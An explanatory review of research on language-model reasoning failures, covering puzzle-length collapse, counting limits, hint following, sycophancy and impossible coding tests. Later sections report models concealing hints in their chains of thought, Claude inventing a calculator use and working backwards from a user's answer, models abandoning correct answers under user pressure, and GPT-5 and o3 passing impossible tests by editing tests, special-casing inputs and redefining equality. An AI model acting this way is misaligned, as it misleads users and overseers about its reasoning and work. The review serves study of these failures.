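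The typing-error explanation has the most direct evidence, because a model sometimes writes down its assumption that the user made a mistake. It also makes the errors more forgivable than the other two explanations do, since people do mistype and misremember riddles, and a model that could never repair a question would be less useful. Fascendini and colleagues consider a related defence, that expecting a trick is reasonable when nearly every riddle has one, and reply that the models still fail to check whether this riddle does. That reply works against a model that never used the word "Monday", but less well against one that considered the word and wrongly decided that the user couldn't have meant it. A few striking examples can't show how many of the errors arise this way.

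Warnings have had mixed results. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho cite an earlier test in which GPT-4o chose "I don't know" only 3.7 per cent of the time when that was the correct answer. When the prompt warned that some questions might be unanswerable, this rose to between 44 and 52 per cent. Many of the original errors therefore came from the model's assumptions about the test rather than an inability to see the problem, but about half remained. Guo and colleagues told their models to choose "None of the Above" after ruling out the other options, and GPT-5.2 still picked a wrong diagnosis in about half the journal cases. Telling the model plainly that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi also failed, because it took the warning itself for the error.

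Thinking has helped only modestly. GPT-6 Sol chose "None of the above" in 80 of the 115 cases where that was the correct answer with thinking off, and in 85 with thinking on. Across the 17 models that Guo and colleagues tested, prompts to reason step by step raised that rate by an average of 2.4 to 8.5 points, depending on the set of questions. If models failed only because they answered too fast, these gains should have been larger.

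A model may even use thinking to find reasons for a bad answer. The questions given to GPT-6 Sol included 100 about an organ that doesn't exist, for which the correct choice was "I don't know or cannot answer". It chose this 4 times without thinking and 9 times with it. But it also picked a substantive answer, as if the organ were real, 40 times without thinking and 63 times with it. Without thinking, it more often chose "None of the above", which the answer key counts as wrong but is more sensible than a substantive answer.

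Looking inside a model could distinguish between explanations that predict the same answer. The Jacobian lens, which showed "spider" before the model answered 8, could be tried on the riddle about the cowboy who leaves on Monday. If the memorised answer overrides the literal one, "horse" should appear as strongly as it does for the original riddle, and removing it should lead the model to give the literal answer. If the model treats "Monday" as a typing error, words such as "mistake" should appear after that word. If it uses the wrong strategy, words such as "riddle" or "trick" should appear before any particular answer, and suppressing them should also improve its answers to riddles it has never seen.

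"Horse" could appear in J-space even when the model is about to answer correctly, since Claude seemed to need "France" there to avoid answering "France". Researchers would therefore have to remove "horse", rather than only look for it, and see whether the model becomes more or less likely to answer correctly.

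## Why accuracy falls as problems get longer

Changing one word in a familiar riddle can lead a model to give the old answer. Length puts a different kind of pressure on a model, because a long problem may just repeat one familiar step many times. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The rules stay the same however many discs there are, but the shortest solution takes 7 moves with three discs and 1,023 with ten.

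In 2025, researchers at Apple reported that models' accuracy fell to zero as the puzzle got larger, which might suggest that the models had not learned a procedure that works at any size. Critics replied that the models could reason perfectly well and had only made mistakes in a very long answer. Both explanations predict eventual failure, so the largest puzzle a model can solve doesn't show which is right, but they predict errors in different places.

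### Apple's four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose puzzles because they could lengthen each one without changing its rules, and a program could check every move. Besides the Tower of Hanoi, they used:

- Checker Jumping, in which $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space. This takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves.
- River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents share a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
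- Blocks World, in which the solver rearranges stacks of lettered blocks into a target pattern.

The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which is built on the same base but doesn't write a long chain of thought. Each model had 25 attempts at each problem size and could use up to 64,000 tokens.

On small puzzles, models without long chains of thought matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, all the models scored zero. Claude's thinking mode solved the five-disc puzzle nearly every time, but the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight discs.

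Reasoning models' chains of thought grew with the size of the puzzle, then shrank near the point where accuracy collapsed, although most were far from the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues interpret this as a limit on how well models can use extra thinking. But a model that recognised the pattern and didn't write out every step would also produce fewer tokens, so token counts alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

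Puzzles that needed more moves weren't always harder. Claude typically made about 100 correct moves in a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi before its first mistake, but it went wrong at about move 4 of an 11-move river crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect this is because large river crossings are rare on the web. McCoy and colleagues gave the same explanation for lower accuracy on rare ciphers.

### Output limits, an impossible crossing and a short program

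Lawsen (2025) blamed the experiment's design in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that Claude Opus largely wrote. One complaint was that some answers were too long for the models' token limits. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for 12 discs takes 40,950 tokens and one for 13 takes 81,910, so no model with a 64,000-token limit could list the 13-disc solution. Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 discs from their revised paper.

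The token limit can't explain the collapse at eight discs, where the answer needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the models failed well before the limit, but argues that they deliberately cut their answers short. One model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. But stopping early doesn't make the moves already listed wrong, and the Apple team's checker found wrong moves, usually around move 40 or 50 of the 255 that eight discs require.

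The complaint about river crossings was right. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), $N$ pairs can cross in a boat with $k$ seats only if

$$k \ge 4 \quad\text{or}\quad N \le 2k - 1$$

With a three-seat boat, the puzzle can be solved for at most five pairs. The Apple team had included puzzles with six or more pairs and marked the models wrong for not solving them. The revised paper stops at five. Its main result for this puzzle still holds, because accuracy mostly collapsed at three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves.

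Lawsen asked models for a program that solves the puzzle instead of a list of moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 all did very well at writing a short function that solves it for 15 discs, although Lawsen ran too few trials to give reliable success rates. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, and that a student who hands an integral to software hasn't shown that they can integrate.

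Both sides have a point. The program shows that the models had the algorithm in some form, so they can't have failed for lack of it. But the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, and a model could recall the program without being able to apply it. A puzzle with an altered rule, for which no published program exists, would be a better test.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a model knows the method and gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others. If one wrong move counts as failure, its chance of solving a puzzle with $n$ discs is

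$$P = p^{\,2^n - 1}$$

| Discs | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | below 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0% | 2% | 66% |

Each extra disc in the Tower of Hanoi doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success. A model that solves one size of puzzle 90 per cent of the time will solve the next size up about 81 per cent of the time, and the sizes after that about 66, 43, 19 and 3 per cent of the time. The model is just as accurate on each move as before, but a graph of its success rate against the number of discs looks like a sudden loss of ability.

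DeepSeek-R1's results are close to what this predicts. It solved 18.2 per cent of the eight-disc puzzles and collapsed at nine discs. A success rate of 18.2 per cent over 255 moves implies that it got about 99.3 per cent of moves right. At that accuracy, it would solve nine discs about 3 per cent of the time, and a set of 25 attempts would have about a two in five chance of producing no solutions.

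Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out chance errors by setting DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero, which makes a model always pick its most probable token. Its accuracy still collapsed, slightly earlier than before. But this setting removes only the randomness in choosing a token. If the most probable token is wrong once in 150 moves, the model will still fail on long puzzles.

The team also found that putting an algorithm in the prompt didn't help. We'd expect this if the models already knew the method for the Tower of Hanoi and were making mistakes as they carried it out. For Checker Jumping, the supplied algorithm tried every possible move and backed out of dead ends. A model following it would still have had to search for the solution, so this was a weak test of whether models can follow prescribed steps.

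Some of the results don't fit a constant rate of slips. Claude first went wrong before move 50 with 12 discs but after move 100 with 10, whereas a constant rate would put the first mistake at about the same move in both. An early mistake in a short river crossing is even harder to explain this way. Lawsen argues that choosing the next move in the Tower of Hanoi takes almost no thought, while other puzzles require planning. The Apple team attributes the early mistakes to river crossings being unfamiliar. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because River Crossing differs from the Tower of Hanoi in both respects.

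Newer models still collapse on these puzzles. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles, three of them from the Apple study. They report high accuracy on small puzzles and a sharp drop beyond a size that depended on the puzzle. They had proposed that a model following an algorithm would get worse gradually, while one matching patterns would collapse. But under the formula above, which they include in their discussion of the Tower of Hanoi, a model that knows the algorithm also collapses, so an abrupt fall is poor evidence that a model lacks the algorithm.

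### Slips and hard steps

A model that lacks a procedure should fail at the same kind of step every time, even in a short problem, and make the same mistake when asked again. Slips, by contrast, should be scattered, and a majority vote at each step should remove most of them. If a model errs on 8 per cent of attempts at a step, the majority of three independent attempts is wrong only about 2 per cent of the time. If it errs on 60 per cent of attempts and always makes the same mistake, voting raises the error rate to about 65 per cent.

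Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found both patterns. They put the best strategy in the prompt, so models such as o4-mini and GPT-5.2 only had to carry it out. In one version, the model saw only the current position and made a single move before starting afresh. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 discs, o4-mini's error rate stayed at or below 8 per cent for every move. An 8 per cent error rate would ruin almost any long attempt, but voting can correct errors of this kind.

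In Checker Jumping, most moves almost never went wrong, but at a few positions o4-mini made the wrong move more than half the time once there were 12 or more checkers on each side. GPT-5.2 had similar trouble with 15. Voting didn't help at these positions because the model kept making the same mistake. Different models struggled with different positions, so the difficulty doesn't seem to come from the puzzle itself.

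The models could often get these hard steps right, even though the steps look like gaps in a procedure. When Pushkin and Abbé asked for the next eight moves instead of one, accuracy improved at the worst positions, perhaps because a bad move soon led to a position that made no sense. They then combined this lookahead with voting. With 13 checkers on each side, which takes 195 moves, o4-mini succeeded in 76 per cent of runs, while voting on single moves had never worked. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 80 per cent of runs with 17 on each side, which takes 323 moves.

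In the Apple study, the models' accuracy on this puzzle had collapsed at about 24 moves. The comparison isn't fair, since the newer models were given the strategy and a program that split up the work, but it does suggest that a model can get through a long sequence if something prevents one bad step from ruining the rest.

### When a model sees its own mistakes

The arithmetic above assumes a model is as accurate at the end of a task as at the beginning. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

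All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But without writing out its working, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, had less than a 50 per cent chance of keeping the total right for 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of mistakes rose, so length was not the only problem. The largest models tested, with more than 200 billion weights, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they also got worse when it contained mistakes.

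Models make more errors after seeing their own earlier errors, which is some of the best evidence that pattern matching contributes to failures on long tasks. A model that continues text in the manner of what came before would do this, because a page full of wrong sums usually goes on with more wrong sums. If the errors were only occasional slips, seeing them would not make further errors more likely.

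The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with thinking turned on, whose accuracy at turn 100 was the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had shifted these models away from continuing the text and toward getting the answer. A simpler possibility is that the models worked out each turn afresh, since their chains of thought didn't refer back to earlier answers. Deleting the history also helped models that weren't using thinking.

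Sinha and colleagues then gave the models many words in one turn and looked for the longest list that each could add up at least 80 per cent of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. DeepSeek-V3, answering without written working, couldn't manage more than six. If accuracy per step is constant and the model never corrects itself, the length at which it succeeds with probability $s$ is

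$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

By this formula, GPT-5 got about 99.99 per cent of steps right and Claude 4 Sonnet about 99.95 per cent. That difference would hardly show on an ordinary test, but it made GPT-5's limit five times Claude 4 Sonnet's. Both models are from 2025. Adding numbers is unusual because the order doesn't matter, so we can infer little from these limits about tasks in which each step depends on the last.

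### Counting until the count fails

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, reduced a long task to an even simpler one, counting identical symbols. They showed a model a row such as "a, a, a" and asked how many symbols it contained. They tested every length in turn, starting with the shortest, and marked each answer as exactly right or wrong. They defined the model's counting capacity as the length that best separates the shorter rows, which it usually counted correctly, from the longer rows, which it usually got wrong.

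The tests covered 205 models, some both with and without thinking. Where a counting limit could be found, the median was 50 symbols and the maximum was 627, although the tests allowed for up to 3,000. The median model lost count after using 0.045 per cent of its nominal context window. Between the oldest and newest groups of models, median counting capacity rose 1.6-fold, while context windows grew about 80-fold.

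Accumulating slips can't explain these failures. If a model miscounted each symbol with a small constant probability, taking its accuracy from 80 per cent down to 20 per cent would require

$$\frac{\ln 0.2}{\ln 0.8} \approx 7.2$$

times as many symbols. In Dai and Fan's data, that drop typically took up only a tenth of the model's capacity. A model that could count to 100 would be lost by about 110. This looks more like running out of room than making occasional mistakes.

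The wrong answers often followed a pattern. Just past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 short in 32 of 47 errors, so it had dropped a hundred but kept the rest of the count. Other wrong answers were round numbers that recurred whatever the true total.

Across 77 models that could answer with or without thinking, turning it on used a median of 224 times as many tokens but left the median capacity unchanged. Dai and Fan's explanation is that written notes need something to refer to. A model can write "forty so far", but when every symbol is the same, the note doesn't identify its place in the row. Thinking did raise capacity in 12 of 13 models when the task was to follow named objects as they swapped places.

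In the first version of *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan argued that models imitate rule-following with a finite set of internal states, like a child counting on their fingers. They reasoned that someone who follows the rule "add one for each item" can apply it to any item and for as long as necessary, whereas every model eventually failed, and changing the symbol or separator moved the limit. In the revised version, they more cautiously treat counting as a possible test of whether a model can keep a running summary of a task, and say that nobody has yet shown that long-running work depends on this ability.

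The revised claim is better supported. People who understand counting also lose their place in a long row of identical marks if they can't tick them off, because their memory is limited even though they know the rule. The effect of the separator is harder to reconcile with the view that models follow a general rule, since sensitivity to that kind of irrelevant detail defines pattern matching. One model counted to 89 when commas separated the symbols but only to 19 when section signs did.

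Dai and Fan studied six open models, which seem to have a real counting procedure that works only over a short range. The researchers copied a model's internal activity at the last few symbols of one row into another row, then added more symbols. In the best case, GPT-OSS-20b continued from the copied count and gave the exact new total in 10 of 13 trials. So below the limit, at least some models keep a running count that causes their answer, as structured reasoning requires. Beyond the limit, a probe still found a weak signal in the early layers that rose with the true count, but in the last layer the signal fell as the count rose.

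### Tasks that take people hours

The length of tasks that models complete has grown quickly, even though a model may be unable to count 700 commas. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this length with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models whose accuracy collapsed on Apple's puzzles, and at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024.

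METR later corrected its method, which cut the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May 2026 it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A 16-hour horizon means that the model fails half of the tasks of that length. If the risk of failure were constant over time, Sinha and colleagues' formula would give a horizon of about five hours at 80 per cent success and 14 minutes at 99 per cent.

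Models can complete long programming tasks despite low counting limits because programming rarely requires a perfect first attempt. A programmer can run the code, see that it fails and fix it. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 1 per cent of steps. Without corrections, it has an even chance of getting through 69 steps. If it catches and repairs 95 per cent of its mistakes, only 0.05 per cent of steps go wrong for good, and it has an even chance of getting through 1,386. In the Apple puzzles, the model could not correct its answer after giving it. Catching errors may also help explain how, as Quanta Magazine reports, an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt in May 2026.

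Dai and Fan found that models with higher counting capacities tend to have longer METR horizons, even after controlling for general ability. The partial correlation was 0.74, but it is based on 24 models, and they found it by searching 66 benchmarks. It also isn't clear that knowing a model's counting capacity improves predictions of its horizon.

A model's performance on long tasks also depends on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments whose rules a player must work out by trying things, and people can solve all of them. When it came out in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.5 per cent. In September, ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, the program that passes information between the model and the game. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that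 used OpenAI's own features for managing context (what the model keeps in view as its record of the game grows).

ARC Prize treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing models from different companies. The gap between the two scores is more informative here, because both came from the same model on the same day. Many of Astra's failures with the standard harness can't have been due to an inability to work out the rules, since it worked them out when the other harness handled its context. The result fits what Sinha and colleagues found when they deleted a model's history, and the gains Pushkin and Abbé got from splitting up a puzzle. It also means that a score on a long task reflects both the model and its harness, and may not hold if a company deploys the same model with different software.

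## How hints, insistent users and impossible tasks change the way a model reaches its answer

A model can fail at a long puzzle even when nobody is trying to mislead it. Pressure can also come from a user who suggests a wrong answer or rejects a right one, or from a task with no legitimate solution. Models often do worse under these conditions, and their answers alone don't show why. A model may have stopped calculating, or it may be calculating as well as before but with a different aim, such as agreeing with the user. Researchers at Anthropic found examples of both in the same model.

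### A square root, a cosine and a suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku three calculations and drew an attribution graph for each. The first required the square root of 0.64. In its written working, Claude found the square root of 64, and the graph contained that step.

The second case was the cosine of 23,423, which Claude can't calculate directly. Claude claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none. The graph shows no calculation, so Claude seems to have guessed the value. It may have favoured likely digits, since the cosine of a random large number is most often close to 1 or −1.

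The third problem also required this cosine, which Claude then had to multiply by 5. This time the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that multiplying by 5 gave 4. In the graph, however, the 0.8 came from the user's answer. Claude had in effect solved

$$5x = 4 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \tfrac{4}{5} = 0.8$$

and presented $x$ as the cosine. The true cosine is about 0.755, which also rounds to 0.8, so a reader couldn't have told from the number that Claude had worked backwards. Interventions showed that it had. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, Claude moved away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggestion, Claude's working ended at the new number each time. Changing the suggestion in the square-root problem had no such effect. Claude sometimes second-guessed itself, but it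 always found that the square root of 64 is 8.

The invented cosine is an imitation of computation. The text looks like a calculation, but no calculation seems to have produced the value, as we would expect from a pattern matcher that has seen many worked solutions. The cosine with the hint is redirected reasoning. Claude divided correctly and used the result to produce its answer, but it was working toward the user's number. An error like this is poor evidence that a model can't reason. One response can contain both imitation and reasoning, since Claude did the division but only claimed to compute a cosine.

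The researchers chose these problems with a clear idea of what they might find. Attribution graphs also don't explain why Claude used the hint at all, because they take attention as given.

Anthropic describes a mechanism that may be related to the invented value. Claude declines to answer factual questions by default, and features for familiar people and things turn off this default. When the researchers activated these "known answer" features, Claude answered that Michael Batkin, a name it didn't recognise, played chess. Claude can also make up an answer without this intervention when it recognises a name but has no other information about the person. A familiar-looking sum might lead Claude to start an answer that it can't finish, but the cosine experiment didn't test this.

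### How often models mention a hint

Tracing a single answer takes hours, so most studies use a quicker test. Researchers add a hint to a question, see whether the model switches to the hinted answer, and check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answer 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

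Young repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong option. The models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of weights a model used for each token hardly predicted how often it acknowledged the hint.

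DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints in 74.8 per cent of cases in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier rate, but this doesn't show that it had become more open. Young's hints were more explicit, the criteria for counting an acknowledgement were broader, and the company that served the model may have updated it. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) used different cues and reported rates of 59 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Comparing these two rates is more informative than looking at either alone, because both models took the same test.

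The scoring method matters too. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, assessed whether the chain of thought relied on the hint. A second method counted certain keywords as an acknowledgement and used three other models to judge the remaining cases.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords and three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
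| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young concludes that models acknowledge social pressure less often than rule-breaking. But the two methods' results differ most for the professor hint. Models seem to have mentioned the professor nearly every time while often giving other reasons for their answers. Whether that counts as disclosure depends on the definition.

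Readers who see only the final answer are much less likely to learn about the hint. A rough keyword count found references to it in about 87.5 per cent of chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but the task was to select one option, so there was little reason for the final answer to repeat the explanation.

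### Hints that arrive through a tool

An AI assistant may learn a user's opinions from emails or browsing history that it retrieves with a tool. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. One scenario concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model either read a plain summary of the user's politics or had to infer them from raw material such as emails. This information was either in the user's message or in a tool's output.

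When an answer matched the user's preference, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned a decision to tailor it. For all 15 models, it did so less often when the model had to infer the preference than when the preference was stated, and less often when the preference came from a tool than when it came from the user's message. The gap between tool and user message was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close this gap.

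To measure silent tailoring, Gema and colleagues calculated

$$\text{UAR} = \text{CFR} \times (1 - \text{VCR})$$

CFR is the share of answers that match the preference, and VCR is the share of those matching answers whose chain of thought records the decision. If half the answers match and 60 per cent of those record the decision, silent tailoring occurs in 20 per cent of all answers.

Some of those matches could be coincidences. Each scenario came with two opposite preferences, so a model that ignored the user and always took the same side would match half the time. The actual rates, averaged over the models, were between 43 and 58 per cent. The researchers kept only scenarios in which the model took no firm position without the cue, which reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it. If preferences from tools influenced the answers less, there would also have been less tailoring to disclose.

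Training can teach a model to use a hint without mentioning it. In an experiment from *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model trained on arithmetic problems with hints that were usually reliable. During ordinary reinforcement learning, it followed wrong hints more and more often but still rarely mentioned them. Training methods that made the answer depend more on the chain of thought made the model mention hints more often, and one also made it more accurate when the hint was wrong.

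Most results on hints do not distinguish imitation from redirected reasoning. A model that follows the professor may have worked backwards from the suggested answer, as Claude did with the cosine. It may instead have copied the answer and added a plausible explanation, or treated an expert's opinion as evidence, which would be reasonable. The changed answer shows that the hint mattered, and the model's failure to mention it shows that the explanation was incomplete, but neither shows how the model used the hint.

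### Twenty-five turns of disagreement

A user who keeps objecting puts more pressure on the model to agree without giving it new evidence. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model puts agreement with the user ahead of accuracy. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in conversations of up to 25 turns. Another language model played a user who was confident, mistaken and impossible to persuade. It read each reply and chose its next argument from 24 tactics, including emotional appeals, fallacies and direct disagreement.

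The team used 100 questions based on a false fact and 100 requests for advice based on a stereotype. Claude Sonnet 5 scored each reply from 0 (stating the user's false claim as a general truth) to 4 (firmly holding the correct position). A score of 0 counted as a collapse and ended the conversation.

| Model | False facts, by turn 5 | By turn 25 | Stereotypes, by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
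| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false facts include two to eight questions per model that the model got wrong before any pressure. Tests with only a few turns would have missed many of the collapses, but the totals don't show that every model weakens as the pressure continues. GPT-5.6 Terra gave way on 45 of the factual questions in the first ten turns, and on only 20 of the remaining 55 in the next 15. The questions left by then may have been those it was most certain about. Gemini 3.1 Pro seems more likely to have weakened over time, since it failed on 51 questions in the first five turns and on 42 of the remaining 49 in the next five.

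Long conversations also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly called a reply a collapse 1 per cent of the time, a model that never gave way would still show a collapse rate of

$$1 - 0.99^{25} \approx 22\%$$

The lowest rates in the table are the least certain. A person who checked 100 of the judge's verdicts agreed with 88. The strict definition of collapse should limit false alarms, but the judge, Claude Sonnet 5, was also one of the models being judged.

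Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's chain of thought, they found the correct position still in it in 50 to 89 per cent of the collapses they analysed. They conclude that models often choose to please the user despite having the right answer. In one conversation, a user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that they detect metal, but gave way at turn 12. In its chain of thought, the model described agreeing as a lie and planned to add a corrective note, but it left the note out of its reply. This case fits redirected reasoning. Other cases are less clear, because a model can repeat the correct position from earlier in the conversation in its chain of thought without using it.

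### Changing an answer for good or bad reasons

A model that never changed its answer would also be unreliable, since users are sometimes right. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) compares harmful and helpful changes of answer in one Qwen and one Llama model. When a user objected to a correct answer, the models switched to a wrong one about 42 and 43 per cent of the time. When a user raised the same objections to a wrong answer, the models corrected it only 12.5 and 14 per cent of the time. If the objections had made the models solve the problem again, we would expect more corrections and fewer new errors.

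A single rate of changed answers hides such differences. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed conversations about 760,000 times with 11 frontier models, comparing each conversation that included a user's objection with the same conversation without it. How readily a model gave way when the user asserted the opposite answer barely predicted how readily it gave way when the user only questioned its answer. On questions with a true answer, one model worked through the problem again and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without writing out any working. Only the first model was clearly reasoning. The second may have been imitating the apologies that often follow a complaint, or it may have decided internally to agree.

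A model's general ability doesn't determine how it responds to pressure. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven frontier models differed greatly in how often they abandoned correct answers, even when their accuracy was similar. They did so more often when the prompt attributed the counterargument to the model itself. The models Young tested were also least likely to disclose a hint when it said they had previously chosen a particular answer, so a model's supposed past opinions seem to be a strong source of pressure.

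### Whether thinking helps a model keep a correct answer

In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode on and off. They asked it 700 general-knowledge questions and followed each with eight objections, such as expressions of doubt, appeals to experts and wrong suggestions. With thinking on, the model abandoned 12 per cent of its correct answers at some point, compared with 30 per cent with thinking off.

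The researchers also examined the model's working at the point where its answer first changed. In one case, a user asked "Are you sure?" after the model answered a question about where tonsillar tissue is found. The model's chain of thought went through the options again and concluded C, but its reply said D. The reply contradicted the working in this way in 50.7 per cent of first changes with thinking on, compared with 12.8 per cent with thinking off. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates a gap between the working and the answer.

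Multiplying their percentages gives a more favourable picture of thinking:

| Share of correct answers | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned, although the working was right | 6% | 4% |
| Abandoned, without right working | 6% | 26% |
| Kept | 88% | 70% |

Thinking removed most of the changes in which the working also failed, and only slightly increased the number in which it didn't. The errors that remain after thinking are therefore mostly ones in which the working didn't fail.

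It isn't clear why models sometimes give a wrong answer after correct reasoning. Li and colleagues examined such cases by measuring the probabilities of the answer letters immediately after the chain of thought. The correct letter was the most probable in 84 per cent of them, and its average probability was 82 per cent. They think something later overrides it. But models usually choose their answers partly at random. If this one did, it would pick a few wrong letters by chance, and the researchers had selected the cases where the answer was wrong, so chance could also explain these errors. Making the model rewrite its answer to match its reasoning did more harm than good, because reasoning written under pressure also contained the user's wrong suggestion.

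Thinking seems to help most when a model can check the answer by working it out again. Qwen3-32B with thinking on abandoned only 4.3 per cent of its correct answers to grade-school maths problems. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), the highest reasoning setting replaced deference with correct answers. With stereotypes, there is nothing similar to calculate. In the 25-turn test by Tang and colleagues, two versions of the small Olmo3-7b model gave way about equally often on false facts. On stereotypes, the version trained to think gave way 62 per cent of the time and the ordinary one 44 per cent. Their training also differed in other ways, so thinking may not have caused the difference.

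More thinking doesn't reliably make a model more open about its tailoring. Gema and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort led OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models to record their tailoring more often, but unrecorded tailoring did not fall as consistently in DeepSeek V4 Pro or Inkling, another large model.

### Tests that no correct program can pass

Programming tasks show what models do when the goal is impossible. Developers usually check code with tests that run it on an input and compare the output with an expected value. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests so that they contradict the written instructions. For example, a model might have to write a function that identifies prime numbers, while a test requires the function to report that 7 is not prime. The model can't both follow the instructions and pass the test, so any pass counts as cheating.

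On tasks from real software projects with one altered expected value, GPT-5 cheated 76 per cent of the time. On the same kind of task with two tests that contradicted each other, it cheated 54 per cent of the time. It did so on only 2.9 per cent of short programming problems with one altered value. The models used four methods:

- They edited the tests, despite an instruction not to.
- They wrote special cases, such as a line that returns "not prime" for 7.
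- They redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true.
- They counted how often a test had called the program, and returned different outputs for the same input.

These are examples of redirected reasoning. To write a program that gives two answers to the same question, a model has to understand what the tests check. The stronger models in the study generally cheated more, but the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so training matters as well as ability.

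The instructions greatly affected how often the models cheated. With looser wording, GPT-5 cheated on as many as 92 per cent of short problems with contradictory tests. When instructed to stop and explain any flawed test, GPT-5 cheated on 1 per cent and OpenAI's o3 on 33 per cent. The loosest prompt included instructions both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, so some of this "cheating" was a choice between conflicting instructions. But GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85 per cent of the time when the prompt didn't mention passing the tests.

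Letting the models resubmit after a failed test raised the average cheating rate on software projects with contradictory tests from 33 to 38 per cent. Letting them flag a task for a person and stop cut GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, but hardly changed Claude Opus 4.1's. The OpenAI models could evidently recognise many impossible tasks, and cheated partly because they had no accepted way to report them. These models are all from 2025, so the rates don't describe the ones in use now.

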